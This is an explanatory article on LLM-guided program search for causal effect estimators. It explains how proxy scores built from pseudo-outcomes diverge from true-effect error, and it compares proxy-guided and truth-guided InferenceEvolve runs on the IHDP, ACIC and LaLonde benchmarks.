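# LLM-guided program search against a proxy metric: how it diverges from the true objective and what that costs

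## What does an LLM-guided program search optimise?

An LLM-guided program search is a method for improving a program automatically. It starts from a seed program, and a large language model (LLM) writes new versions, called candidate programs. A separate piece of code, the evaluator, runs each candidate and gives it a score. The search keeps the candidates that score well so that the LLM can build on them. The evaluator stays fixed for the whole search.

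Computer scientists have evolved programs by variation and selection for decades. The older methods mostly changed code at random, which usually breaks a working program. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) say that LLMs differ because their edits respect the language's syntax and build on the logic of the original program.

### One turn of the loop

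*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives a single turn of the search in six lines of pseudocode. The software first draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others as inspiration. It then builds a prompt from their code, their scores and some instructions. In a worked example about an image classifier, the prompt includes an accuracy of 0.796 for an earlier program and 0.862 for the current one, along with a request for a new idea. The LLM replies with an edit, in this case a deeper network and a different training rule. The software applies the edit to the parent to produce a new candidate, which the evaluator runs and gives one or more scores. The software then stores the candidate and its scores in the database, where a later turn may draw it as a parent.

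Running candidate programs can take far more compute than writing them, so many systems start with a quick test. *InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which evolves programs for estimating causal effects, first runs each candidate on about a tenth of the data available to the search. It runs the candidate on the rest only if the output is valid.

Three systems come up repeatedly in this field. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced FunSearch, which evolves one short function inside a fixed skeleton. They used it to find a larger eight-dimensional cap set (a collection of points no three of which lie on a line) than any previously known. AlphaEvolve, its successor at Google DeepMind, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers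 with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier general-purpose method needed 49. Within days of AlphaEvolve's announcement, the Hugging Face community article *OpenEvolve* (2025) announced OpenEvolve, an open-source version of the same design. Wang and colleagues built InferenceEvolve on OpenEvolve.

### The archive

The contents of the database determine which programs the LLM is given next. A search that kept only its best program would tend to get stuck at a local optimum, a program that every small change makes worse even though a very different program would do better. AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve guard against this with variants of MAP-Elites, an algorithm that predates LLM-guided search (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*).

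In MAP-Elites, the user picks a few features that describe a solution, other than its score, and divides each into ranges. The ranges form a grid of cells. Each new solution goes to the cell that matches its features, and each cell keeps only the highest-scoring solution found for it so far. Mouret and Clune give the example of designing fast robots with height and weight as the features. The grid then holds the fastest tall and heavy robot, the fastest tall and light one, and so on. A tall robot that is slow compared with robots in other cells stays in the grid as long as no robot in its own cell is faster, and a modified copy of it may later land in another cell and replace the robot there.

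For programs, the features have to describe code. The *OpenEvolve* package documentation on PyPI lists two built-in features, code length and structural difference from other programs, and users can add their own. Its sample configuration includes three top-scoring programs and two diverse ones in each prompt. Many systems also divide their programs among "islands", populations that evolve separately for a time. FunSearch periodically empties the worst half of its islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from one of the remaining islands.

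This diversity widens the range of programs tried, but it provides no more information about the goal, because programs in every cell are still compared using the same score.

### The score is the only link to the goal

In FunSearch's cap set task, the evaluator is a few lines long. It checks that the points form a valid cap set and returns the number of points. An invalid set gets no score. The mathematicians wanted a large cap set, and the score is the set's size, so a higher score is progress by definition.

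Human knowledge also enters the search through the text and code the LLM was trained on and through advice in the user's prompt. This can matter a lot. When Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small examples of a certain kind of point set, its results were much worse than the best known construction. Once they told it in the prompt what size was possible, it improved immediately and eventually matched that size. But such advice affects only which candidates the LLM proposes, and the score still determines which ones survive. Novikov and colleagues allow a second LLM to grade properties that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity, but the search uses those grades only as additional scores or to discard candidates.

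The search therefore does not favour the better of two candidates that differ only in something the score leaves out, however much the user cares about the difference. A rising score is also ambiguous. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) lists several possible causes: a new algorithm, better settings for an old one, a recombination of ideas the LLM had already learned, or a program that has merely adapted to the peculiarities of its evaluator.

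### A goal that nobody can measure directly

Counting the points in a cap set is easy, but a causal effect, which is how much an action changes an outcome, never appears in the data. Causal effect estimation is therefore a good test of what happens when the score differs from the goal.

Consider a job training programme and its effect on earnings, an example that Wang and colleagues also use. Each person $i$ has two potential outcomes: $Y_i(1)$, what the person would earn after taking the training, and $Y_i(0)$, what the same person would earn over the same period without it. The individual effect is the difference, $\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Since nobody both takes and skips the training, the data contain only one of the two:

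$$Y_i = T_i\,Y_i(1) + (1-T_i)\,Y_i(0),$$

where $T_i$ is 1 for people who took the training and 0 for everyone else. The missing one is the counterfactual outcome. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of the individual effects, $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)]$.

In a randomised experiment, we can estimate the effect of training by comparing the average earnings of people who trained with those of people who did not, because only chance separates the groups. Outside an experiment, people choose whether to enrol, and anything that influences both that choice and later earnings will distort the comparison. This is called confounding. *Labour by Design* (2022) describes a well-known case, "Ashenfelter's dip", in which people tend to sign up after their earnings have fallen, so part of the later rise may be a recovery that would have happened anyway.

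The National Supported Work programme in the United States, which assigned training at random in the 1970s, showed how much confounding can distort estimates. *Optimal transport weights for causal inference* (2021) reports the experiment's estimate of the gain as 1,794 dollars, with a confidence interval from 551 to 3,038. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from general surveys and tried to recover the experimental answer, but the best statistical corrections of the time failed to do so. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, judge that such methods do sometimes reproduce an experiment's result, and that researchers now have better tools for telling when to expect this. Even the experiment gives only an average effect, with a wide margin of error, and can't show the effect on any individual.

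To estimate effects without an experiment, statisticians rely on covariates, the things recorded about each person before treatment, such as age, schooling and past earnings. Write these as $X$. The propensity is the chance of treatment for people with given covariates, $e(x) = P(T=1 \mid X=x)$. Two conditions then carry most of the weight. Unconfoundedness (which Panagopoulos (2026), in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated*, calls conditional exchangeability) requires that, among people with the same covariates, who gets treated has nothing to do with their potential outcomes. Overlap requires that people of every kind under study have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated, $0 < e(x) < 1$. A third condition, consistency, just says that the outcome in the data is the potential outcome for the treatment the person actually received. Together they give

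$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid X=x] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[Y(1)\mid T=1, X=x] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=1, X=x].$$

The first equality uses unconfoundedness and the second uses consistency. Overlap ensures that there are treated people with covariates $x$ to average over. The same argument works for $Y(0)$. Subtracting the result for $Y(0)$ from the result for $Y(1)$ gives the average effect for people with covariates $x$ in terms of observed quantities.

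The weak point is the assumption of unconfoundedness. If motivation affects both enrolment and earnings and no survey recorded it, the formula gives a wrong answer, and the data will generally not reveal the error.

There are many ways to turn the formula into an estimate, such as predicting each person's outcome with and without treatment, weighting people based on their propensity, or combining the two. Each approach needs nuisance models, which predict the outcome or the chance of treatment and are used only to estimate the effect. Wang and colleagues argue that these choices form a very large but well-structured space, which suits a program search. In their main setting, a candidate program is a function that takes a table of covariates, treatments and outcomes and returns an estimated effect $\hat\tau_i$ for every person.

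### Measuring the error

If the true effects were available, there would be two natural ways to grade such a program. The first has the awkward name of √PEHE, for the root of the "precision in estimation of heterogeneous effects". It is the root mean squared error over the $n$ individuals in the data:

$$\sqrt{\text{PEHE}} = \Bigl(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat\tau_i-\tau_i)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

The second is the ATE error, which compares only the averages, so that errors in opposite directions cancel:

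$$\text{ATE error} = \Bigl|\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat\tau_i-\tau_i)\Bigr|.$$

Suppose training raises one person's earnings by 2,000 dollars and does nothing for another, and a program estimates 1,000 for both. Its ATE error is zero and its √PEHE is 1,000. Somebody deciding whether to fund the programme might be content with that; somebody deciding whom to enrol would not. (Some papers, among them *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025), report PEHE without the square root, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.)

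Both formulas contain $\tau_i$, which is unknown in a real study. Researchers therefore use semi-synthetic benchmarks, which combine real people's covariates with simulated outcomes. The designer writes a formula to generate both potential outcomes for each person, gives the estimator only one of them, and uses both to grade its estimates.

IHDP, a popular benchmark of this kind, starts from a randomised trial of specialist home visits for premature infants. Its designer removed some of the treated infants so that the groups would no longer be comparable, leaving 139 treated and 608 untreated infants with 25 covariates each (*Reliable Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, 2025). A formula generates the outcomes, and in the version that *Estimating treatment effects from single-arm trials via latent-variable modeling* (2023) uses, a constant makes the average effect on the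 treated exactly 4. Another benchmark, ACIC 2016, takes the covariates of 4,802 real individuals and simulates both the treatment and the outcomes.

A second advantage of simulation is that the designer can make sure that conditions such as unconfoundedness hold, whereas in real data they are generally untestable (*Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, 2022). Researchers can also easily simulate more datasets, called replicates, and use some for the search while holding others out for a final test. However, the "true" effects are true only of the simulation. Panagopoulos warns that benchmarks of this type can build in assumptions about how outcomes arise, and a method may do well because it happens to share them.

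### True objective and proxy

For an estimator, the true objective is a small error against the real causal effects. An evaluator can compute that error on a semi-synthetic benchmark. On data from an actual training programme, it has only covariates, treatments and observed outcomes, so any score it returns must be a proxy, a measurable substitute for the true objective. Wang and colleagues ran their search on the same benchmarks with truth-guided runs, in which the evaluator used the true effects, and proxy-guided runs, in which it used only scores built from pseudo-outcomes, numbers computed from the observed data to stand in for the missing effects. The general worry about proxy-guided runs is known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value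 alignment*).

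## How can a causal estimator be scored when the true effect is unknown?

*In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) sorts the scores computable from observed data into three families. Factual scores measure how well a program predicts the observed outcomes. Plug-in scores compare the program's estimated effects with those of a second effect model. Pseudo-outcome scores compare the estimated effects with a number computed for each person, which may be far from that person's effect but is right on average.

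Let $\mu_1(x)$ be the average outcome of treated people with covariates $x$, and $\mu_0(x)$ that of untreated people with the same covariates. Under unconfoundedness, overlap and consistency, the difference $\tau(x)=\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)$ is the average effect for people with covariates $x$. Two people with the same covariates may still respond differently, but a program that uses only covariates gives them the same estimate. This does not affect comparisons between programs, because the expected squared error against individual effects equals the expected squared error against $\tau(x)$ plus a term that is the same for every program (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*).

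### Predicting the observed outcomes

Suppose a program predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment, $\hat\mu_1(X_i)$ and $\hat\mu_0(X_i)$, and subtracts one from the other. The factual score is the error of whichever prediction the data can check:

$$\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl(Y_i-\hat\mu_{T_i}(X_i)\bigr)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

The attraction is that the evaluator needs no models of its own, so it has none to get wrong. But an effect is a difference between two predictions, and the size of the errors in the predictions doesn't determine the error in the difference. Curth and van der Schaar give a small algebraic example, which looks like this with earnings in dollars:

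| | With training | Without training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 20,000 | 18,000 | 2,000 |
| Program A | 20,500 | 17,500 | 3,000 |
| Program B | 23,000 | 21,000 | 2,000 |

Program A misses each outcome by 500 dollars and Program B misses each by 3,000, so A has the better factual score. But the effect is the difference between the two predicted outcomes. A's errors are in opposite directions, so they add up in the difference, and A overstates the effect by half. B's errors are in the same direction, so they cancel and B gets the effect exactly right. This conflict arises when data are limited or the model has the wrong form, as is usual. With unlimited data and a correct model, the outcome predictions would be perfect, and so would the effect estimates.

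Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, shows the same problem in a simulation where treatment has no effect on anyone. The outcome follows a jagged curve in a single covariate. On one side of zero, 90% of people receive the treatment, and on the other side 10% do. Kennedy fitted one curve to the treated people and another to the untreated. The two curves had different errors, so subtracting one from the other produced a complicated "effect" instead of a flat line at zero. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, describe a related problem. Many regression methods shrink their coefficients towards zero to avoid overfitting. If an analyst fits the two groups separately, the method may shrink each group's coefficients by a different amount, which can push the estimated effect away from zero even when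 the true effect is zero everywhere.

Factual scores are also limited because they check predictions for treated outcomes only on people who took the treatment, who may differ from everyone else. They cannot grade a program that estimates effects without predicting outcomes. This rules them out for InferenceEvolve, whose candidate programs in the main setting return effects but no outcome predictions. They are still useful for checking parts of an estimator. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (2025) recommends discarding an outcome model whose error on held-out data is about as large as the variance of the outcome, but advises against using this error to choose between different kinds of effect estimator.

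### Comparing with a second effect model

A plug-in score can grade any program that returns effects. The evaluator fits its own effect model $\check\tau(x)$ on held-out data and measures the distance to it:

$$\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl(\check\tau(X_i)-\hat\tau_i\bigr)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}.$$

The simplest version fits one outcome model to the treated and another to the untreated, then subtracts the second model's predictions from the first's. *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2022) calls this the T score.

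The drawback is that the score rewards programs for matching the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator's model estimates the effect of training at 2,600 dollars when the true effect is 2,000, a program that also answers 2,600 gets a perfect score and one that answers 2,000 does not. The evaluator could use a better effect model, but the score was supposed to help find the best one. Curth and van der Schaar also expected and found congeniality bias, in which the score favors programs built like the evaluator's own model.

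### Building a pseudo-outcome

An evaluator can use a pseudo-outcome without settling on a finished effect model. For example, suppose a group of people have identical covariates and 20% of them receive the treatment by chance. Half the group would have an outcome of 7 without treatment and 10 with it, and the other half would have 3 and 6. The effect is 3 for everyone, and the mean outcome is $\mu_1 = 8$ with treatment and $\mu_0 = 5$ without it.

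The simplest pseudo-outcome divides each outcome by the chance of the treatment the person received, and puts a minus sign in front for untreated people. A treated person with an outcome of 10 gets $10/0.2=50$. An untreated person with an outcome of 7 gets $-7/0.8=-8.75$. Neither number resembles 3, but the average over the group is

$$0.2\times\frac{8}{0.2}-0.8\times\frac{5}{0.8}=8-5=3.$$

Dividing by the propensity makes up for how few people are treated, since each treated person represents five members of the group. But these numbers are noisy, with a standard deviation of about 19 for an effect of 3.

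The doubly robust pseudo-outcome reduces the noise by starting from a prediction and using the observed outcome only to correct it. An evaluator can build it in four steps:

1. Split the people at random into two folds.
2. On one fold, fit the nuisance models, namely the outcome models $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_0$ and the propensity model $\hat e$.
3. For each person in the other fold, compute the predicted effect and add the weighted residual, which is the gap between the observed and predicted outcome divided by the chance of the treatment received. For untreated people, subtract it instead.
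4. Swap the folds and repeat, so that everyone has a pseudo-outcome.

In symbols, write $\hat\Delta_i$ for the predicted effect, $\hat\mu_1(X_i)-\hat\mu_0(X_i)$, and $r_i$ for the residual, $Y_i-\hat\mu_{T_i}(X_i)$. Then

$$\tilde\tau_i=\begin{cases}\hat\Delta_i+r_i/\hat e(X_i) & \text{for treated people,}\\ \hat\Delta_i-r_i/(1-\hat e(X_i)) & \text{for untreated people.}\end{cases}$$

If the models are right, the treated person with an outcome of 10 has a predicted outcome of 8 with treatment and 5 without it, and a propensity of 0.2. The pseudo-outcome is therefore $3+(10-8)/0.2=13$. A treated person with an outcome of 6 gets $3-2/0.2=-7$, and the two average to 3, the true effect. Untreated people get 0.5 or 5.5, which also average to 3. The standard deviation over the whole group has fallen from 19 to 5.

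The split matters because a flexible outcome model trained on this person's data might reproduce the outcome of 10. The residual would then be zero, and so would the correction.

### What "doubly robust" means

The pseudo-outcome has the right average as long as either the outcome models or the propensity model is right. For example, if the evaluator has the correct propensity of 0.2 but predicts 6 for treated outcomes, where the truth is 8, the predicted effect falls from 3 to 1. Treated people then have residuals that average 2. Dividing these by 0.2 and averaging over the whole group adds $0.2\times 2/0.2=2$, which brings the average back to 3. If instead the outcome models are right and the propensity is wrong, the residuals average zero in each treatment group, so the correction also averages zero despite the wrong weights.

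If the prediction and the propensity are both wrong, an error remains. With a prediction of 6 and a propensity of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the average is $1+0.2\times 2/0.4=2$. In general, the bias depends on the product of the errors in the two kinds of model, so when both errors are small, the bias is much smaller. Kennedy used this to bound the error of an estimator that regresses the pseudo-outcomes on covariates. Up to constant factors, its expected squared error exceeds that of a regression on the true differences by at most the product of the nuisance models' mean squared errors. In the simulation with the jagged curve, this kind of estimator had almost 20 times less variance than one based on the simple weighted outcomes.

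Double robustness does not protect against an unrecorded confounder such as motivation. With such a confounder, even perfect nuisance models yield only $\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)$, which is not the causal effect.

A more common problem is that propensities near 0 or 1 can produce very large pseudo-outcomes, as *CATE meets ML* (2021) also points out. With a propensity of 0.01, the treated person above would get $3+2/0.01=203$. A common remedy is clipping, which raises any propensity below a floor such as 0.05 to that floor and caps high propensities in the same way. This person's value would fall to 43. But clipping deliberately makes the propensity wrong, so for people with clipped propensities the average is right only if the outcome models are. Mahajan and colleagues also tested scores that switch to a plug-in estimate for people with extreme propensities.

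### How a noisy target can rank programs

A target of 13 for a true effect of 3 looks useless, but a score has to rank programs, not grade any one person. Saito and Yasui (2019), in *Counterfactual Cross-Validation*, work out when it does so correctly. Write the gap between pseudo-outcome and estimate as $(\tilde\tau_i-\tau_i)-(\hat\tau_i-\tau_i)$, where $\tau_i$ now stands for $\tau(X_i)$, and square it:

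$$(\tilde\tau_i-\hat\tau_i)^2=(\hat\tau_i-\tau_i)^2-2(\hat\tau_i-\tau_i)(\tilde\tau_i-\tau_i)+(\tilde\tau_i-\tau_i)^2.$$

The first term is the program's true squared error, and the last is the noise in the pseudo-outcome, which is the same for every program. The middle term averages to zero if the pseudo-outcome equals the true effect on average among people with the same covariates, and the program's estimate depends only on those covariates. The expected squared distance to the pseudo-outcome is then the true squared error plus a constant.

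In the example group, the constant is 25. A program that answers 3 for everyone has an expected squared distance of 25, and one that answers 5 has 29. The difference of 4 equals the difference in their true squared errors.

In a finite sample, the middle term is not exactly zero, and it can reverse the ranking. With 25 people from this group, the program that answers 5 would win about 16% of the time, and with 100 people, about 2%. Saito and Yasui's bound on the variance of this term shrinks with more data and grows with the noise in the pseudo-outcomes. The choice of nuisance models therefore affects which program wins, even when the score is right on average. *Robust estimation of heterogeneous treatment effects in randomized trials leveraging external data* (2025) chooses these models to keep the noise small.

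Ranking programs is also easier than measuring each one's error. Subtracting one program's score from another's removes the constant, and Guo and colleagues show that estimating the difference reliably requires only that the product of the outcome and propensity errors be small. Estimating a single program's error reliably requires both to be small.

The condition that the estimate depends only on covariates is easy to overlook. The pseudo-outcome of 13 contains that person's own outcome of 10. Fitting the nuisance models on the other fold doesn't change this, because the residual still uses the outcome. If a program's estimate also uses the outcome, the estimate and the pseudo-outcome can share noise, and then the middle term no longer averages to zero. In the extreme case, a program that returns the pseudo-outcome itself, 13, has a distance of zero but a true error of 10.

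Statisticians usually prevent this by keeping the data separate. Guo and colleagues assume that the test data are independent of the data used to fit the estimators, and *Structure-Adaptive Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Kernel Methods* (2026) uses three separate sets of people to fit the candidates, build the proxy and make the final choice. InferenceEvolve's candidate programs receive the outcomes of the same people whose effects they estimate, so this independence is not guaranteed. A search also has many chances to find programs that score better because of shared noise.

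### The R-loss

Nie and Wager proposed another score, which works with what is left of the outcome after accounting for covariates. Let $m(x)$ be the average outcome of everyone with covariates $x$, treated or not. Then

$$Y_i-m(X_i)=(T_i-e(X_i))\,\tau(X_i)+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero for people with the same covariates and treatment. In the example group, $m$ is $0.2\times 8+0.8\times 5=5.6$. Treated people average 8, which is 2.4 above $m$, and this is the effect of 3 times $1-0.2$. Untreated people average 0.6 below it, which is 3 times $0-0.2$. The R-loss measures how well a program's estimated effects explain these gaps. Write $u_i$ for a person's outcome minus the prediction $\hat m(X_i)$, and $v_i$ for the treatment indicator $T_i$ minus the estimated propensity $\hat e(X_i)$. The loss is

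$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(u_i-v_i\,\hat\tau_i)^2.$$

Here too, the evaluator predicts $\hat m$ and $\hat e$ for each person using models that weren't trained on that person. Nie and Wager designed the loss for both fitting and tuning effect models.

Curth and van der Schaar place the R-loss in the pseudo-outcome family, because it equals a weighted squared distance to $u_i/v_i$ with weights $v_i^2$. For the treated person with an outcome of 10, that pseudo-outcome is $4.4/0.8=5.5$, much closer to 3 than 13 is. But with correct nuisance models, the weights average $e(x)(1-e(x))$, which is largest when the probability of treatment is one half and close to zero when it is near 0 or 1. A program can therefore do well on the R-loss while making large errors for people who almost always or almost never get the treatment, even though √PEHE counts those errors in full.

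### The proxy for individual effects in InferenceEvolve

Wang and colleagues combined these ideas into one score for IHDP, ACIC 2016 and the job training benchmark based on LaLonde's data. Their evaluator uses two folds. It fits the outcome models in two ways, with ridge regression (a linear method) and with boosted decision trees, and averages the two resulting pseudo-outcomes. The propensity model is a logistic regression clipped to between 0.05 and 0.95. The evaluator then computes three quantities:

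- individual fit $D$, the root mean squared distance between the program's estimates and the pseudo-outcomes;
- average effect $A$, the absolute difference between the program's average effect and the mean of the pseudo-outcomes;
- the R-loss divided by the variance of the outcome, $R$.

It averages each over the replicates in the search and combines them into a loss,

$$L=0.5\,\phi(D)+0.3\,\lambda\,\phi(A)+0.2\,\phi(R),\qquad \phi(x)=\frac{\log(1+x)}{1+\log(1+x)}.$$

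The function $\phi$ maps any positive number to between 0 and 1, so that a component in large units can't dominate the others. The search maximises $1/(1+L)$. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2, 1 and 5, so the weight on the average effect ranged from 0.06 to 1.5, and at its highest was three times the weight on individual fit. They report that the final proxy scores were fairly stable when they changed the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

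The truth-guided runs maximised a simpler score:

$$\frac{1}{1+\log(1+\sqrt{\text{PEHE}})+\lambda\log(1+\text{ATE error})}.$$

The proxy therefore replaces the true effects with estimates, adds the R-loss, and squeezes the components differently. In the example group, these changes remove most of the difference in score between two programs. One correctly answers 3 for everyone, while the other answers 1 for a random half of the people and 5 for the rest, so both get the average effect right. The truth-guided score is 1 for the correct program and 0.48 for the other. With correct nuisance models and a very large sample, the proxy scores are 0.718 and 0.714. The proxy still ranks the correct program first, but a small amount of sampling error could easily reverse a gap of 0.004. The gap is so small because noise in the pseudo-outcomes gives even the correct program a large distance, and $\phi$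 is nearly flat at large values.

### The proxy for panel data

The fourth benchmark, ACIC 2022, comes from a health policy competition and has a different structure. Its data are a panel of yearly records for the same medical practices, before and after some of them entered a programme. The outcome is average monthly spending per patient. A candidate program returns a single estimate for each replicate, the average effect on the treated practices weighted by their number of patients, with a 90% interval. The truth-guided runs scored candidates on the error of that estimate and on how close the intervals came to containing the true effect 90% of the time.

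A standard approach to such data is difference-in-differences. If spending rises by 100 in treated practices and by 60 in untreated ones, the estimated effect is 40. This relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme. Researchers often assume this only for units with similar covariates. *Doubly Robust Difference-in-Differences Estimators* (Sant'Anna and Zhao, 2018) presents a method for that case. It combines a model of how outcomes change in the untreated group with a propensity model, and its estimate approaches the true effect in large samples if either model is correct. The method still relies on parallel trends, which nobody can test directly.

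Wang and colleagues' evaluator computes an estimate of this kind for each replicate and uses it as the target in place of the true effect. The loss is

$$L=0.6\,\phi(E)+0.25\,\lambda\,C+0.15\,\phi(W).$$

$E$ is the average absolute distance between the program's estimate and the target, and $W$ is the average width of its intervals. $C$ depends mainly on the hit rate $h$, the share of replicates in which the program's interval contains the target. With 20 replicates or fewer, $C=\phi(|h-0.9|/0.9)$. With more than 20, that term makes up 70% of $C$, and the other 30% penalises intervals whose average width differs from $2\times1.645$ times the standard deviation of the targets across replicates. That product is the width of a 90% interval for a normal distribution with that standard deviation.

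These interval terms measure something slightly different from what a user wants. The hit rate counts intervals that contain another estimate rather than the true effect. If a program's estimate and the target share the same error, the interval can contain the target and miss the true effect. The standard deviation of the targets also mixes estimation error with real differences in the effect between replicates, so it may lead to intervals that are too wide.

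The loss penalizes width separately because a program could otherwise raise its hit rate by returning very wide intervals. This penalty is weak when intervals are already wide, because $\phi$ flattens out. Doubling the average width from 50 to 100 adds less than 0.004 to the loss through this term. The loss therefore has to discourage excessive width mainly through the hit rate, which counts against a program when it is above 90%, and through the comparison with the spread of the targets.

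## What did proxy guidance cost compared with guidance by the truth?

In the InferenceEvolve experiments (Wang and colleagues, April 2026), the average error of proxy-guided runs was twice that of truth-guided runs on ACIC 2016, 17% higher on IHDP, and 7% higher on the LaLonde job training data. On ACIC 2022 it was lower. Error varied widely between runs, and only someone who knows the true effects can tell which runs went well.

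### The two sets of runs

Wang and colleagues ran 96 truth-guided searches, 24 on each benchmark. They varied the main LLM (GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview), the weight $\lambda$ on the ATE error or, for ACIC 2022, on interval coverage (0.2, 1 or 5), the share of replicates available to the search (20% or 50%), and the random seed (two values). The 48 proxy-guided searches, 12 per benchmark, all used the 20% setting, so the comparison is with the 12 truth-guided searches per benchmark at that setting. Raising the share to 50% made little difference to the truth-guided searches.

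A run lasted 100 iterations, each producing one candidate program. The main LLM wrote about 80% of the candidates and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the rest. Both models rewrote the whole program each time instead of editing a few lines. At the end of a run, the researchers took the program with the highest search score and measured its true error on the held-out replicates, whichever score had guided the search. The numbers of replicates were small. Searches used 5 on IHDP, 10 on LaLonde, 20 on ACIC 2016 and 30 on ACIC 2022, and the final tests used four times as many.

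On the first three of these benchmarks, the seed program was an X-learner, which estimates effects in two stages. First, it fits one outcome model to treated people and another to untreated people, and uses them to fill in each person's missing outcome. If someone earned $20,000 after training and the model for untreated people predicts $18,500 for the same covariates, the imputed effect is $1,500. Second, it fits one effect model to the imputed effects of the treated and another to those of the untreated, then blends the two. The seed for ACIC 2022 was a difference-in-differences regression that GPT-5 wrote from a single prompt.

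The strongest baseline estimators tested included BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which predicts outcomes by adding up the predictions of many small decision trees, and the causal forest, whose trees are built to separate groups of people with different treatment effects.

### The average cost

The table gives errors on held-out replicates, with standard errors across the 12 runs. The cost is the percentage by which the mean error under proxy guidance exceeds the mean error under truth guidance. LaLonde errors are on a normalised scale. The ACIC 2022 error is the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the estimated average effect across replicates, in dollars of monthly spending per patient.

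| Benchmark and error | Strongest baseline | Truth-guided mean | Proxy-guided mean | Cost | Best truth-guided run | Best proxy-guided run | Runs beating baseline (truth, proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP, √PEHE | 2.411 | 1.392 ± 0.021 | 1.632 ± 0.311 | +17% | 1.22 | 1.034 | 12, 10 |
| IHDP, ATE error | 0.110 | 0.081 ± 0.005 | 0.084 ± 0.003 | +4% | 0.063 | 0.074 | 12, 12 |
| ACIC 2016, √PEHE | 1.283 | 1.011 ± 0.042 | 2.037 ± 0.196 | +101% | 0.858 | 1.504 | 12, 0 |
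| ACIC 2016, ATE error | 0.147 | 0.114 ± 0.011 | 0.170 ± 0.008 | +49% | 0.087 | 0.156 | 12, 0 |
| LaLonde, √PEHE | 0.765 | 0.704 ± 0.016 | 0.754 ± 0.017 | +7% | 0.598 | 0.693 | 10, 8 |
| LaLonde, ATE error | 0.048 | 0.057 ± 0.004 | 0.070 ± 0.005 | +23% | 0.033 | 0.054 | 2, 0 |
| ACIC 2022, RMSE | 23.40 | 22.58 ± 2.39 | 19.72 ± 1.33 | −13% | 14.41 | 16.85 | 6, 10 |

Only the ACIC 2016 result is clear-cut. If we treat the runs as independent, the gap in √PEHE is about five times its standard error on ACIC 2016 and about twice its standard error on LaLonde. On IHDP and ACIC 2022, chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one observed. These comparisons are rough because the 12 runs in each group used different LLMs and values of $\lambda$ instead of repeating one set-up.

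The percentage loss from proxy guidance is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the search gained overall. On LaLonde, the proxy-guided runs were 7% worse than the truth-guided runs, which was most of the benefit of searching, since the truth-guided runs were on average only 8% better than BART and the proxy-guided runs were 1.4% better. On IHDP, the proxy-guided runs kept most of the gain, with 32% lower error than BART compared with 42% lower for the truth-guided runs.

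### ACIC 2016: no better than where it started

The covariates in ACIC 2016 come from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, a study of pregnancies and births. According to *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021), the organisers used them to build 77 simulation settings that differ in the shape of the outcome formulas, the degree of confounding and overlap, and how much the treatment effect varies between people. Wang and colleagues used five settings with 40 simulated datasets each, and drew the replicates for each run from these 200 datasets.

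With the truth to guide it, the search improved the seed by changing how it blends its two effect models. Call the effect model fitted to treated people $\hat\tau_1(x)$ and the one fitted to untreated people $\hat\tau_0(x)$. The evolved program takes a weighted average of the two. The weight on $\hat\tau_0(x)$ is the estimated propensity $\hat e(x)$, and $\hat\tau_1(x)$ gets the rest, so a person with a propensity of 0.2 gets 80% of the estimate from $\hat\tau_1$ and 20% from $\hat\tau_0$.

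The imputed effects behind $\hat\tau_1$ depend on predictions of untreated outcomes, and those predictions are most reliable where most people are untreated. It therefore makes sense to give $\hat\tau_1$ more weight where the propensity is low. The seed uses the overall share of treated people as the weight for everyone. The evolved program estimates each person's propensity with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees.

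The published code excerpts also show that the evolved program swapped the seed's weights, which were the wrong way round. The seed had weighted $\hat\tau_1$ by the share of treated people and $\hat\tau_0$ by the share of untreated people. In the run described in the supplement, √PEHE fell from 1.225 for the seed to 1.028. A different truth-guided run with GPT-5 combined three estimators, giving more weight to those that did better in cross-validation. Most of the final truth-guided programs on this benchmark stayed closer to the seed, with 18 of the 24 being X-learners.

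None of the 12 proxy-guided runs beat the causal forest on √PEHE or ATE error. The best run had a √PEHE of 1.504, 17% worse than the causal forest's, and the average was 59% worse.

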